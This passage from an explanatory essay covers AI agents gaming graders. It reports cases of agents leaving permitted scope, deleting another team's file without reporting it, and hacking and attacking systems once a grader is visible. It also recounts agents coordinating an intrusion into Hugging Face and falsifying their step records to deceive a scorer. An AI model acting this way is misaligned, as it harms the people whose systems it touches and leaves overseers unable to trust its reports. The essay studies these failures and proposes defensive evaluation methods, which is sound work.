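The gap between the top four rows and the bottom two is too large to be due to chance in a few runs. The differences among the top four are harder to interpret. An agent that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%, and so would an agent that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A hospital choosing between these two agents would want to know whether that one scenario resembled its own work.

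Results for single scenarios show how much an agent's behavior depends on the situation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes Gray Swan's tests of another model, Beam. Beam stayed within the permitted scope of a security exercise in all five runs where it could finish that way, but left the scope in four of the five runs where it could finish only by leaving. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 20. An agent that looks honest on tasks it can do may therefore behave differently on tasks it can't, and a faulty test can make a task impossible that the agent could otherwise do.

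Other measures give different rates of cheating. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 11%, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, Gemini at 75% and Grok at 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Claude again does much better than Gemini and Grok, although IT Brew doesn't say which versions of those two were tested. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in small machine-learning tasks, seven leading agents cheated in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed the validity of the result lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. In HackBench, however, agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly banned it. Its tasks were different, and a ban may work better than a reminder about validity. So a cheating rate depends on the tasks and instructions as well as the model.

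The scenarios also include damage that no check of the task itself would find. In Faisal's example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. A grader that measured free space would give it full marks. A grader that read the commands would see the deletion, but it would also need to know that the file was in use. Gray Swan knows this because it built the environment, but a company that runs an agent on its own systems may find out only when the other team complains.

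### What agents expect the grader to reward

Unlike the text of a summary, an agent's behavior can change when it has signs that a grader is present. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. It reports that, at some stages of training, several leading models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward.

In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on how faulty graders might produce such behaviour. They used reinforcement learning to train a large Claude model on 80 environments where they knew cheating could earn a reward. They then placed it in simulations based on recent security incidents, where it attacked systems it had no permission to touch. The model they had started from never did so.

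According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the trained model behaved no worse than an ordinary Claude model on tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do things it otherwise refused to do by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

The blog's author finds this partly reassuring, because it suggests that the harm from faulty training tasks may stay within similar tasks. But it also makes agents harder to test, since this model would pass a safety test that had no obvious grader. Ordinary work can also contain something that looks like a grader. The hospital's agent, for example, has to make a test pass, which closely resembles the faulty training tasks.

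The experiment shows what can happen when a developer deliberately trains on bad environments, but not how much of this happened in any released model. Other studies disagree about how far the effect spreads. The forum post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks later misbehaved in every kind of test, including by sabotage. The post itself reports a case in which cheating did not lead to severe misbehaviour. The difference in training methods may explain the conflicting results.

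John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggests that the type of grader matters too, according to a tentative reading of his view in Astral Codex Ten. A model can hack an automatic check, but it can only flatter or manipulate a grader that applies a rubric. Models may treat people like rubric graders, so their misbehaviour towards people would be subtler. He offers this as an interpretation, not an experimental result.

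### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated and published their report as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

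Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also read their records to check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the scorer worked, and less by wanting to steal answers.

The scorer did not check the agents' records in this way, but the agents believed it did, and this led them to look for ways to falsify the records. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data expressed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. When agents explained their reasons, they said they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

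Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment from the company, which could remove non-public information from the report. They studied only agents that had used the message board, and they inferred motives largely from what those agents wrote. The evidence that the scorer mattered to the agents is still strong, because the agents already had the answers and kept working on how to make them look legitimate.

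This is a serious problem for step grading. Developers read the records of an agent's steps because a bad method can produce a good result, but an agent that expects this has a reason to make its method look good. The graders in earlier sections faced outputs that exploited their mistakes. Graders of agents may also face a policy that changes the evidence they rely on.

### Keeping the evidence out of the agent's reach

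The hospital can reduce these problems before it chooses a grader. It could keep 500 dose calculations that pharmacists have checked on a computer the agent can't access, and run the repaired program on them. An agent would then gain nothing by altering the visible test. If its program gave the right dose in all 500 cases, the hospital would have better grounds for accepting the result than a reward model's score for a summary could provide, because the program's purpose is to calculate correct doses.

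The system that carries out the agent's commands should write the record in a place where the agent can't edit it. To find effects outside the task, the hospital could compare the shared systems before and after each run and ask their users whether anything is missing. These checks take time, so the hospital might run them on every change to the dose program but only on a sample of routine jobs.

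The hospital should also include some tasks that can't be done as stated, and give full marks to an agent that stops and explains why. Otherwise its grader will favour agents that always find a way to pass. To measure this, the hospital could pair 40 honest reports of faulty tests with 40 runs that passed the same tests by altering them. If the grader prefers the run that altered the test in 30 of those pairs, it isn't safe to train on, however accurate it is on ordinary tasks.

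Finally, the hospital could run the same 200 tasks with and without any mention of scoring. If an agent broke a rule in 2 runs without the mention and in 24 when the instructions described a grader, the lower figure would be little help in predicting how the agent will behave on the dose program, where it can always see a test.
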